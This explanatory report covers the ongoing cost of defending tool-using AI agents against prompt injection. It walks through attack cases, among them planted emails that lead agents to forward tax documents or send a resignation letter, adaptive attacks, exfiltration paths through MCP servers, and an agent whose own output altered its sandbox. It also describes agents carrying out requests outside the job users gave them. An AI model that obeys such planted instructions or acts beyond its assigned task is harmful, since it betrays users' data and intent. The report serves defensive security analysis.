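# The recurring cost of securing AI agents, and how tools and users enlarge the attack surface

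## How AI agents are attacked and defended

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, often over many steps. A tool is a function the model can call to do something, such as read email, search the web, run code or send a payment. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can act on a bad answer in someone's mailbox or bank account. Tools also fetch text that strangers wrote, so people with no access to an agent can still try to steer it.

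Many developers connect models to tools through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, and typically gives them access to a file system, a database, a team chat or a calendar. When an agent uses several servers at once, the application that runs it combines all their tools into a single list, and the model chooses from that list as the task requires, according to the standard's documentation (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

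### One task, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize their unread email. The model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and descriptions of the tools, followed by the user's request. It responds with a tool call, a short structured message that names the email tool and gives its arguments. The application, rather than the model, passes this call to the right MCP server and adds the returned emails to the conversation. The model then runs again on the whole conversation and either calls another tool or writes the summary.

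*AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attacks against agents, represents the model's input as a triple, C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is the data, which covers tool outputs, web pages, retrieved documents, stored memory and messages from other agents. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as information, not as instructions, but it receives all three as text in the same input.

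In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why that matters. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Database programmers had a similar problem, which they can now prevent by passing a customer's input to the database in a form that the database will never execute. Language models have no equivalent. Whether a sentence in an email works as an instruction depends on the model's training and the text around it.

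An attacker may need only the user's email address. In a hypothetical case from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asks about all their unread mail, so the agent opens a message containing instructions to forward the user's tax documents to the attacker. If the agent follows the instructions, it searches for the documents and sends them. OpenAI also demonstrated a real exploit that its own automated attacker had found in Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. The attacker planted an email in a test inbox, and when the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. This staged demonstration shows that such an attack can work from start to finish, but not how often it happens to real users.

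That attack needed two things, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls a source and a sink, terms from older security engineering. The source is a way to influence the system, in this case the planted email, and the sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, in this case the ability to send mail. An attack path is a route from content an attacker controls, through the agent, to a harmful action. An agent that could read mail but not send anything might still produce a distorted summary, but it could not mail out a tax return.

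### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The email attack is a prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into content an agent reads so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of the user. Some researchers call this "indirect prompt injection", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses "agent hijacking" in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to do what its safety rules forbid. People constantly confuse the two, as the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained.

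Which defences can help depends on whether the attack is a prompt injection or a jailbreak. A request for confirmation is useful against prompt injection, because the person who sees it wants the attack to fail, but it is useless against a jailbreak, because that person is the attacker. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps against jailbreaks but may do little against an injection that asks for something ordinary, such as forwarding a document. Forwarding the document in the example is wrong only because the user never asked for it.

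*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test of whether agents recognise whose instructions to follow. In each of the 100 scenarios, the planted text is meant to trigger a tool call that is unrelated to the user's task and not necessarily harmful. In one, the user is booking a tutoring session and the injection is meant to make the agent log vital signs in a health tracker. An agent therefore can't pass the test just by refusing actions that look harmful.

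When several people share an agent, the two kinds of attacker can overlap, because something one user writes may later appear as data in another user's task. The first user is then in the same position as the stranger who sent the email.

### Guardrails

A guardrail is any safeguard that a developer, operator or user puts on an agent. Guardrails sit in different places, and the planted email would reach them in roughly this order.

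An input filter tries to detect attacks in the email before the model reads it. OpenAI says such filters work poorly against well-developed attacks, which increasingly resemble scams aimed at people. To catch one, the filter essentially has to detect a lie, often without the context it needs to do so. Lists of forbidden phrases are even weaker because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

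The next defence is to train the model to give the system prompt and the user precedence over text from tools, and to recognise and ignore attacks. OpenAI says most of the attempts it knows about to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model refuses. This is the company's own account, and it leaves out any attempts that went undetected.

If the model still follows the email's instructions and proposes a tool call, permission rules, enforced by ordinary code outside the model, check the call before it is executed. A rule might forbid forwarding mail to addresses outside the company. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes the field as having converged on enforcing policy at this point. The advantage is that such a rule holds however persuasive the email was, but it also makes the agent less useful. David C relays a strict version, from an exchange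 between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model processing text from some party has only that party's privileges. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have no forwarding tool, even when the user wanted something forwarded.

An output filter checks data before an agent sends it. OpenAI's Safe Url, for example, looks for cases where an agent would send information from a conversation to a third party. It then either blocks the transmission or shows the user what the agent was going to send.

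That second option is user confirmation, which many applications also require before a purchase or an outgoing email. The MCP specification's page on tool calls, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call, and it leaves the design of the confirmation prompt to each application. Confirmation also depends on the user's attention, which may lapse after many harmless requests.

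A sandbox is a closed-off environment where an agent can run code without damaging anything outside it. It matters a great deal for agents that write software, but it offers almost no protection in the email example, because the email tool is meant to send mail.

The final defenses are monitoring and incident response. The operator logs the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, watches for unusual patterns, and fixes the vulnerability when an attack succeeds. David C expects most attackers to need some practice on their target, so a run of failed tool calls can be an early warning.

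### Attack surface and attack success

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a system's *attack surface* as every point on its boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The email agent's attack surface consists of the inbox it reads and whatever it can send or change. A web browser adds every page the agent might open. OpenAI describes the places where a browser agent may encounter hostile text as "an effectively unbounded surface area".

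Researchers usually measure how well a defence works by the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as an attack. Some studies count each attempt. Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack competitions, recorded 8,648 successes in more than 272,000 attempts in one competition, or about 3%. Other studies count scenarios and let the attacker try many times in each. Kurakin and colleagues do this and report the attack resistance rate, the share of scenarios in which no attack worked. The two methods can give very different impressions of the same model. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a company could truthfully advertise a 1% attack success rate, even though an attacker with 100 attempts per scenario would break about 63% of the scenarios (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

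The definition of success matters as much. When *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* re-scored one set of recorded agent runs, the attack success rate was 21.7% under a rule that counted any use of the tool the attacker wanted, and 1.2% under a rule that also checked the arguments. In the email example, the looser rule would count forwarding a lunch invitation to a colleague as a successful attack. The paper also reports a faulty test program that dropped 91% of the attacks before they reached the agent but still counted each one as a trial.

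Attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker revises them in response to how the defence behaves. These are called adaptive attacks, while static or fixed attacks use the same text every time. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested both kinds against seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections worked on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and the adapted ones on 30.66% to 95.41%. Part of the increase comes from repeated attempts, since the adaptive attacker had up to 64 tries at each task, but real attackers can also try many times.

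### Build cost and upkeep

Before launch, the developer defends an agent by choosing its tools, writing the first permission rules, setting up the sandbox and training the filters. The expense of this work is the build cost. Upkeep is the recurring work and expense of keeping those defences effective for as long as the agent runs.

In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) describes how Google keeps its defenses up to date. Google's staff and outside researchers look for new attacks, and a security team reproduces each one, checks it for duplicates and assigns it to someone. The team then generates variants of the attack for training and testing. The fix depends on the guardrail. Permission rules need a quick configuration change, machine-learning filters need retraining, filters that use a prompted language model need rewritten instructions,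 and the underlying Gemini model needs further training of its own. OpenAI did similar work after its resignation-letter exploit, retraining the model behind Atlas, strengthening the safeguards around it and shipping an update.

Neither company says what any of this costs. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) mentions thousands of hours of red teaming (using people or software to attack one's own system and find weaknesses) on prompt injection alone. It does not separate the hours spent before launch from those spent after, so nobody can work out the cost of upkeep from this figure.

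Securing an agent also takes upkeep because its tools, data sources and users change. Under the MCP standard, a server may change the tools it offers, and an application can pick up the new list in the middle of a conversation. Permission rules written at launch were designed for the tools, data sources and users the agent had then, so they may not suit a new tool, a new data source, or a new group of users with access the first group lacked.

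Opinions differ on how much upkeep will remain in the long run. OpenAI expects to be working on prompt injection for years and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it. David C shares the doubt but puts most weight on design, especially ordinary code that limits what a deceived agent can do. An agent limited in this way should need fewer urgent repairs. A third possibility is that models become hard to fool. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude fall for less than 1% of the attacks reused from a public competition. But their own stronger automated attacks still succeeded against Gemini models, so the low figure may partly reflect the age of the competition attacks.

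Three questions underlie this dispute: why an agent's defences need work for as long as it runs; how each added tool, data source and user enlarges the set of possible attacks; and what is known about measuring the defensive work.

Evidence about attacks on AI agents and defenses against them comes in several kinds, which answer different questions. Theoretical arguments can establish that a guarantee is impossible, or how fast the number of attack paths can grow, but not whether anyone will use those paths. In controlled experiments, researchers measure the effect of changing one thing, such as the number of tools, usually with invented tasks and simulated mailboxes. Public competitions attract hundreds of inventive people, who pursue whatever the prizes and scoring rules reward. Measurements of deployed tools and real traffic come closest to ordinary conditions, but they omit undetected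 attacks. Case reports show how a particular agent failed and how its makers repaired it, but don't count the agents that did not fail. Cost accounts bear most directly on the recurring cost of security, but the companies that write them decide what to include.

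## Theory: why defences do not stay finished

People who expect the defences of AI agents to need permanent upkeep usually give three reasons. A language model reads instructions and data in one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. Attackers study the defences they meet and adapt to them. And the agent changes as its operator replaces the model, adds tools and finds new uses for it. These reasons apply to some guardrails much more than to others.

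### One stream of text

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a database attack that dates from the 1990s. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. The fix was the parameterised query, which separates input from commands in a way that no rewording of the input can bypass.

If a recruiter's software asks a language model to score CVs, a candidate can hide a line of text in theirs telling the model to approve it. The hidden line influences the model's predictions just as the rest of the text does. Developers can train the model to favour the recruiter's instructions, or put markers around the CV, but David C sees these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", a reference to the "confused deputy", which is security engineers' term for a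 privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its powers for them.

OpenAI also doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, and compares it to online scams. People have never stopped falling for scams, but most still use email every day. A permanent problem can still take fairly little effort to manage, and OpenAI is optimistic that it can keep reducing the real-world risk.

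These are informal judgements. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to turn the single-stream argument into a theorem. A typical language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, using the same table for all text. The word "forward" therefore gets the same numbers in a user's request as in a stranger's email. Later layers of the model mix in context, so the numbers may drift apart. Pant and colleagues ask how well an ideal observer could tell, from one such internal representation, whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

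P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the ideal observer would still be wrong 5% of the time.

The raw embeddings of instructions and data certainly overlap, because both use the same words. Pant and colleagues found that 62% to 82% of the tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages, depending on the tokenizer. They assume that instructions and data also overlap in the deeper layers, where the model selects an action. Their measurements on a small Llama model fit this assumption but don't prove it.

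The rest of the proof is about training, which can cover only some versions of a request. An attacker can paraphrase the request, translate it, encode it or add meaningless characters, so the number of versions is unlimited. Good behaviour on the versions developers train and test on does not guarantee good behaviour on the others. Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence working entirely inside such a model can guarantee the same decisions about tools, refusals and memory for every version of the same content.

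The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a version that fools the model exists, still less that an attacker will find it. Much the same could be said of almost any system that learns from examples. When Pant and colleagues tried five injection techniques on two small models, both models refused every time. The theorem also concerns consistency, and a model that obeyed every planted email, however it was worded, would be consistent but insecure.

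Some designs fall outside the theorem, either because they keep trusted and untrusted text apart inside the model or because a separate program decides which tool calls go ahead. *ASIDE* (2025) attempts the first. It rotates the embeddings of data, so that "forward" in an email is represented by different numbers from "forward" in the user's request. Models with this change scored better on tests of separating instructions from data, even without special safety training. Pant and colleagues count *ASIDE* as outside their theorem, which seems generous, because the marked text still enters the same computation as the user's instructions. They argue elsewhere in their paper that knowing where text came from does not stop it from influencing the result.

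Even perfect separation would leave a problem that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, illustrate with a travel refund. An email asks for the refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. If the agent can't check whether the approval is real, an honest email and a forged one look identical, so it has to treat them the same way. If it pays with probability p, it pays the forger with probability p and turns away the honest claimant with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1 however the agent is trained.

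A human clerk who couldn't reach the head of department would be in the same position. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that such look-alike pairs need not exist in every deployment, since a signed approval or a question to the user would let the agent tell them apart. They expect the problem to become more common as agents act with less supervision.

A separate input filter has limits too. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no fast filter can work for some models. The attacker hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, a message that nobody can read without doing a set amount of computation. The large model can do that computation, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't, so it can't tell the puzzle from an innocent prompt. This matters because operators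 want filters that cost less to run than the models they protect. However, the proof relies on a specially constructed model, whose behaviour Ball and colleagues concede may be contrived. They have ruled out a fast filter that works for every possible model, but how well a filter works on any particular product is still an open question.

### Attackers adapt

A weakness that nobody finds creates no work. For upkeep to be permanent, attackers have to keep finding new ones.

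*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason to think that defences will not stay finished. The defender has to commit to a design, and the attacker can then choose an attack to suit it. Early on, developers added lines such as "browsing: disable" to a model's instructions, and attackers soon learned to write "browsing: enable". Nasr and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle of assuming that the attacker knows how the system works. They adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time.

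Attackers who move second do not always win. Codebreakers also move second, but Nasr and colleagues point out that many systems stay secure because breaking them would take more computation than anyone has. Language models are different because rewording a planted email takes almost no effort, and there is always another version to try. The argument from adaptation therefore depends heavily on the argument about the single stream. If attackers had only a limited number of wordings to choose from, developers could eventually block them all.

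Attackers also need to learn whether an attempt worked. Anyone can open an account with a public product and practise on it. Someone targeting a company's internal agent may get only a few tries and never see the results. The operator of an internal agent might therefore have less upkeep than the maker of a popular browser agent, even if both use the same model.

OpenAI responds by attacking its own agent before others do. Its automated attacker uses the company's computing power and can read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. If this works, successful attacks by outsiders should become rarer and more expensive. The defence still needs upkeep, because OpenAI has to keep running the attacker and repairing the weaknesses it finds.

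### The agent changes

A guardrail can also fail because something around it has changed, even if attackers have learned nothing new.

Replacing the model affects the most guardrails at once. The new model lacks any resistance that the developer trained into the old one, unless it gets the same training. Safety instructions in the system prompt may not work on the new model either. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) uses the term "prompt debt" for prompts that nobody owns, tests or documents. Such prompts often contain phrases whose purpose everyone has forgotten, such as a stray "IMPORTANT!!!", and some depend on one version of a model.

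Filters have a related problem, which *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) described in Google's software long before there were AI agents. Suppose a filter scores each email for suspiciousness and blocks anything above 0.8. If the developer retrains the filter, the scores may shift, and 0.8 may no longer be the right threshold.

A new model can be safer in one respect and still weaken a different guardrail. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a Llama model with SecAlign, a version of it trained to resist prompt injection. They asked both models to summarise ordinary emails with 4,300 human-written injections hidden in them, and to warn about anything suspicious. Neither model sent any email on an attacker's behalf, but the original model flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. An operator who relied on these flags to detect attacks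 would have received nearly two-fifths fewer warnings after switching to SecAlign.

After changing the model, the operator needs to rerun attack tests on the whole agent, check that the old prompts still work as intended, and set the filter thresholds again using fresh examples. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists red-team regression tests, which repeat earlier attacks to check that old repairs still hold, as part of maintenance. It also lists a procedure for restoring the previous version, which an operator will want if the tests go badly.

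New and updated tools mainly threaten permission rules and output filters. If an email agent gets a calendar tool, a rule against sending mail outside the company won't stop the agent from inviting an outsider to a meeting and pasting a confidential document into the invitation. Testing the calendar tool by itself might not reveal this, so the operator has to repeat the old email attacks with the calendar available and check that the output filter inspects invitations as well as messages.

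*Persona Guardrail* (2026) discusses filters that compare every request and response with a written description of what the agent is for. Companies often change the prompts, tools and data sources of agents already in use, so they have to update the description each time. If they don't, the filter may block legitimate uses of a new tool or let harmful ones through.

Changes in how people use an agent are harder to notice, because there may be no update to prompt a test. They can undermine monitoring, which depends on knowing what normal use looks like. Sculley and colleagues recommend limiting the actions a system can take and alerting staff when it reaches a limit. A limit of 20 emails a day might suit one person's assistant, but a sales team would reach it constantly, and staff would soon ignore the alerts.

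An agent also has no history from which to judge what a new user wants. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested this in 300 scenarios, in which a user gave the agent a limited job and someone then asked it to do something outside that job. Three leading models carried out 30% to 36% of these requests when they had no earlier exchanges to go on, and 7% to 25% after a run of legitimate requests. Tests on established accounts could therefore make an agent look safer than it will be for a department that has just started using it. When the users change, the operator should repeat such tests with new accounts, adjust the monitoring to current traffic, and find out whether the new users read the confirmation requests.

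### Older software

Software engineers knew long before language models that a program needs work after its release, even when nobody attacks it. Meir Lehman began studying the subject in the late 1960s with IBM's OS/360 operating system, and his work led to eight "laws of software evolution". Lehman and Ramil (2001) state the laws in their later form in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*. Under the law of continuing change, a program becomes less and less satisfactory to use unless people keep adapting it. The law of declining quality is that a program will *appear* to get worse, even if its code has not changed, unless its maintainers adapt it to changes in its surroundings.

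Lehman's laws apply to what he called E-type programs, which do a job in the real world and have to satisfy the people who use them. An AI agent is clearly one of these. An S-type program only has to match a fixed formal specification, so a list-sorting routine that was correct in 1980 is still correct now.

Lehman's laws are less firmly established than the word "law" suggests. Critics complained that he had started from a single unusual system and had not defined his terms precisely. *Towards a better understanding of software evolution* (Neamtiu, Xie and Chen, 2011) tested all eight laws on nine open-source programs, with 705 releases and a combined 108 years of history. Only continuing change and continuing growth held for every program, while declining quality did not clearly do so. Even the support for continuing change is weaker than it looks, because the study only included programs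 that were still actively maintained, which ruled out any that had worked for ten years without an update.

The work of Sculley and colleagues is closer to the problem of AI agents. They build on technical debt, a metaphor Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for the extra work that moving quickly in software development creates later. They argue that machine-learning systems incur extra debt because their parts are so entangled that "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, an engineer might add a second model to correct the errors of an existing one. If someone later improves the original model, the combination can get worse, because the second model is still correcting errors that no longer occur.

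A filter tuned to catch the attacks that one model misses could fail in the same way. Sculley and colleagues also warn that improving one part of a system can make the whole worse if that part's remaining errors become more like those of the other parts. If an operator moves both the agent and its filter to the same new model, each might improve on its own, but an email attack that works on one would be more likely to work on the other.

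But technical debt can be cleared. Much of what Sculley and colleagues describe comes from shortcuts, such as missing tests and old inputs that nobody removed, and more careful engineering would avoid a good deal of it. Only the work of keeping up with a changing world seems unavoidable. Their paper therefore only partly supports the idea of permanent upkeep, and it suggests that some of the work now going into agents is needed because they were built in haste.

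*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026) examines comments in which programmers admit to taking shortcuts in language-model software. Such comments were about as common as in other machine-learning software, and the largest share, 30%, concerned deployment and monitoring. The study could cover only shortcuts that programmers knew about, and it did not measure security work specifically.

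### Rules outside the model

The best reply to the argument that defences need permanent upkeep is that ordinary code can't be persuaded. A rule against sending email outside the company only compares the recipient's address with a list of approved addresses, so however an attacker rewords the request, the rule will block an email to any address that isn't on the list.

In Lehman's terms, a rule like this is an S-type program. But Lehman and Ramil add that S-type parts take on E-type characteristics once they operate inside a larger system, because their specifications have to change as the world does. If the company buys another firm, the rule will block mail to new colleagues until someone changes the list. This upkeep is easier to manage because it follows the company's own decisions, which the security team can usually learn about in advance, rather than attackers' new methods.

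Such rules may also last quite well. In the programs that Neamtiu and colleagues studied, developers changed the interfaces between parts about a tenth as often as the code behind them. A permission rule depends mostly on a tool's interface (its name and arguments), so the rule should still work after many updates to the tool. But those were mature programs written in C, and the interfaces of new agent tools may change much faster.

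Defences written in code can still fail. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports two kinds of failure that security researcher Ariel Fogel described at a conference. In some attacks, a list of approved commands worked as written but made the attacker's job easier, because it already allowed the agent to run everything the attack required. In others, the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox, so the sandbox was never really outside the model's control.

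Something similar happened with buffer overflows, an older attack in which data overwrites part of a computer's memory and runs as code. Pant and colleagues recount that chip makers introduced a way to mark areas of memory as data that the processor must not run. Attackers responded by stringing together pieces of code that the program was already allowed to run. The new protection worked as intended, but defenders still had more to do. Pant and colleagues estimate that mature defences took about three decades to develop.

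Strict rules make an agent less useful, so operators will be tempted to make exceptions. If an exception requires judgement, the model or a person must again make the decision.

Permanent upkeep therefore describes trained resistance and text-reading filters well, since they may need work whenever attackers find a new approach or the agent changes. It describes permission rules and sandboxes less well, since they need attention mainly when the agent or its surroundings change, or when someone discovers that they allowed too much from the start. User confirmation falls in between. Code can ensure that the user is asked, but an attacker can still make a harmful action look routine to a tired user.

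### The missing rate

Theory can't predict how fast defences decay. Pant and colleagues come closest, with a version of their formula that includes the attacker's computing budget. They expect trusted and untrusted text to become harder to tell apart as this budget grows, but they have not proved it, and the formula has no time variable. They also mention that many defences are broken within weeks of publication, but this is an observation about research papers and does not follow from their theorem.

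Nasr and colleagues studied whether a defence can be broken, and say they did not study how hard it is to break. Technical debt has no agreed unit either. Sculley and colleagues warn that a team can work quickly for some time before the full cost of its debt becomes clear.

This is a serious gap for anyone planning a budget. Suppose an engineer needs two weeks to deal with each new successful attack. The repairs would take up nearly half of that engineer's year if attackers found one a month, but the company would hardly notice the expense if they found one every five years. Everything that Pant, Nasr, Lehman and their colleagues have argued is compatible with either rate.

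## Theory: counting attack paths through tools, data sources and users

Every new tool gives attackers more to work with. A tool adds the same number of places where data can enter or leave an agent, however many tools the agent already has. But it adds far more routes between those places when the agent has many tools than when it has few.

### The attack surface metric

Michael Howard of Microsoft made the first attempt to measure an attack surface. He listed the features of Windows that attackers often used, such as open network sockets and guest accounts, gave each a weight and added up the weights. Both the list and the weights relied on expert knowledge of Windows, so the method was hard to apply to other software. *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) presents a more systematic metric for software in general.

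They count three kinds of resource. Entry and exit points are the parts of a program that receive data from outside or send data out. Channels are the means of connecting to the program, such as a network socket. Untrusted data items are things like files and cookies, which last from one session to the next and which an attacker may also be able to read or write. Each resource contributes

damage potential ÷ effort

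where damage potential reflects the power an attacker would gain by misusing the resource, and effort reflects the access rights the attacker would need first. Adding up the contributions gives three totals, one for each kind of resource.

In an email agent, the tool that reads incoming mail would add a lot to the attack surface, because an attacker needs only the user's address to reach it. A payment tool has more damage potential than a calendar tool. The person measuring the attack surface decides how much more, and Manadhata and Wing concede that the choice of numbers is subjective.

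They also proved a theorem about two versions of a system, A and B, that are identical except that A has at least one extra resource. Every potential attack on B is also a potential attack on A, and A has at least one that B lacks. This is the formal version of the claim that each new tool enlarges the set of possible attacks. However, a "potential attack" here means any run of the system in which data enters or leaves, so the ones a new tool adds may be harmless. The theorem also doesn't quantify the increase.

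Manadhata and Wing make the pessimistic assumption that every part of a program has flaws, because nobody can predict which parts will. Most of the security patches they examined in open-source programs such as Firefox reduced the measured attack surface, which is some evidence that the metric tracks real security. But they use it only to compare similar systems, because totals for dissimilar systems can mislead. A program with 1,000 entry points that contribute 1 each scores worse than one with a single entry point that contributes 999, although the first is intuitively safer. Comparing an email agent with a coding agent would have the same problem.

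*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) adapts the idea to agents by counting the medium-risk and high-risk tools that the model can see at each step of a task. It also reports a weighted count, because a plain one would treat transferring money and updating a calendar entry as equally risky. By this measure, an agent with 40 tools can have a small attack surface if the application shows the model only two at a time. An application could get a perfect score by hiding every tool, so the paper also measures how often a task fails because the agent never saw a tool it needed.

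All these measures are sums. That is reasonable for ordinary software, where a programmer decides where each piece of data goes. A login name, for example, goes to the password check and never to the printer. In an agent, everything passes through the model, so text from any source can influence any later call. The security company Invariant Labs points out that an agent may use any possible combination of its tools while it runs. The measures omit these combinations because they add up each contribution separately.

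### From sums to products

Take an agent that reads outside content from five sources: web pages, shared documents, support tickets, chat messages and calendar invitations. It has access to four stores of private data (files, a customer database, a contact list and private code) and three outward channels (web requests, replies to tickets and invitations to outsiders). To steal data, an attacker needs one of each, so the number of possible theft paths is

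5 × 4 × 3 = 60.

A fourth outward channel raises the total from 60 paths to 80. The number of parts in the agent grows by 8%, from 12 to 13, while the number of paths grows by a third. A sixth source would have added 12 paths, and a fifth store 15. In general, a new member of one group adds as many paths as the sizes of the other two groups multiplied together.

One MCP server can add to all three groups. An email server lets strangers send text to the agent, and lets the agent read the user's private mail and write to anyone. Adding this server to the original agent doubles the number of paths to 6 × 5 × 4 = 120. Counting servers can therefore badly understate the growth in paths. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official server alone offers more than 90 tools.

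Many harmful actions don't involve private data. To make an agent delete files or send a payment, an attacker needs only a source and a dangerous tool as the sink. *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (2026) treats sources and sinks as events in a task rather than tools. An agent that reads 30 outside documents and then takes five sensitive actions has 150 source–sink pairs, even if it used only two tools. Long tasks therefore add paths, much as large collections of tools do.

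All 80 paths in the example leave through one of four outward channels, so four well-written permission rules could in principle cover them all, and a fifth channel would need only one more rule. Whether a model follows a planted instruction, however, may depend on which tools it has and what they return, so an operator who relies on the model's training to resist such instructions has many more combinations to test. Adding paths is therefore a much bigger problem for trained resistance than for permission rules, provided that the operator knows every outward channel.

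### The lethal trifecta

The three groups in the example come from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), which warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An outsider needs private data to steal, untrusted content through which to instruct the agent, and external communication to get the data out. If any of the three is missing, the product above is zero, so there are no theft paths however large the other two groups are.

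Defenders can therefore choose what to remove. Willison reports that when researchers find such a flaw in a commercial product, the vendor usually fixes it by blocking the channel that sends data out. But it is difficult to find every such channel. A tool that loads an image from a web address can pass data to whoever runs that address, and so can a link that the agent shows the user. The example counts three outward channels, but there might be five or six.

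The trifecta is also easy to assemble by accident. MCP encourages people to mix tools from different makers, none of whom can see the whole combination. Sometimes a single server is enough, as with GitHub's, which could read public issues filed by anyone, access private code repositories and publish text in a pull request (a proposed change to a project).

How easily an attacker can trick an agent that has all three depends on the agent, although Willison writes that it can be done "easily". *AgentXploit* (2026), which searches the source code of agents for attack paths, notes that finding a candidate path does not establish that anyone can exploit it. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) tested ten chains of real MCP tools, each with all three ingredients, and ran each chain ten times with requests for confirmation turned off. In each run, a user asked the agent in Cursor, a code editor,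 to read outside content that contained instructions to find private data and send it out. The attack worked in 36 of the 100 runs, with successes per chain ranging from none to eight out of ten. The chain that never worked required the agent to send out work plans as the name of a folder in a music collection. Counting paths gives that chain the same weight as one that reads a file and emails it.

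The choice of model mattered even more. The same paper tested one common chain in five applications, with three versions of the planted text. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while about three-quarters of attempts succeeded against DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The texts were fixed, so an attacker who adapted them might have done better against the stronger models. The 60 paths in the example are places where an attack could happen, but a good model may block most attempts on any of them.

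### Pynt's study of 281 servers

Pynt (2025), a security software vendor, published the best-known figures on how risk grows with the number of servers. Its researchers examined 281 popular MCP setups from public documentation and well-known open-source frameworks. They classed a setup as high risk if it both processed input from untrusted sources and exposed a sensitive capability, which could be anything from basic file operations to calls to cloud services. This test is looser than the trifecta because it does not require a way to send data out.

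Yosef estimates in *Quantifying Risk Exposure Across 281 MCPs* that 9% of single servers were high-risk, compared with 52% of three-server combinations and 92% of ten-server combinations. *MCP Poses Security Risks*, a DeepLearning.AI article, adds a figure of 71% for five servers and notes that Yosef did not disclose how he made the estimates.

Simple probability comes close. Let A be the share of servers that take in untrusted content, B the share with a sensitive capability, and c the share with both. Someone picks n servers at random. The chance that none of them takes in untrusted content is (1 − A)ⁿ, and the chance that none has a sensitive capability is (1 − B)ⁿ. Subtracting both from 1 removes the cases where the servers have neither trait twice, so they have to be added back once. The chance that the n servers include both traits is then

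1 − (1 − A)ⁿ − (1 − B)ⁿ + (1 − A − B + c)ⁿ.

Pynt reported that 72% of servers had a sensitive capability (B) and 9% had both traits (c). With these values, the formula comes very close to the published results if A is 22% or 23%, giving 51% or 52% for three servers and 92% or 93% for ten. But Pynt's own figure for A is 13%, which gives only 33% and 75%.

The most likely explanation is that the 13% and 72% leave out the servers that had both traits. Adding the 9% back to each gives A = 22% and B = 81%, and the formula then matches every figure Pynt published. This is an inference from the arithmetic, as Pynt has not said that it counted this way and its wording suggests otherwise.

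| Servers | Published figure | A = 13%, B = 72% | A = 22%, B = 81% | Chance that at least one server is high-risk by itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 36% | 22% | 36% | 17% |
| 3 | 52% | 33% | 52% | 25% |
| 5 | 71% | 50% | 71% | 38% |
| 10 | 92% | 75% | 92% | 61% |

The last column, 1 − 0.91ⁿ, counts only servers that have both traits by themselves. The gap between it and the published figures comes from pairs of servers that have the two traits only between them, such as one that reads web pages and another that runs commands. An operator who vets servers one at a time would miss these pairs.

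Almost any set of three or more servers includes one with a sensitive capability, so the risk depends almost entirely on whether any server in the set takes in untrusted content. If Pynt's estimates are right, an operator could lower the risk most easily by being strict about the 22% of servers that do.

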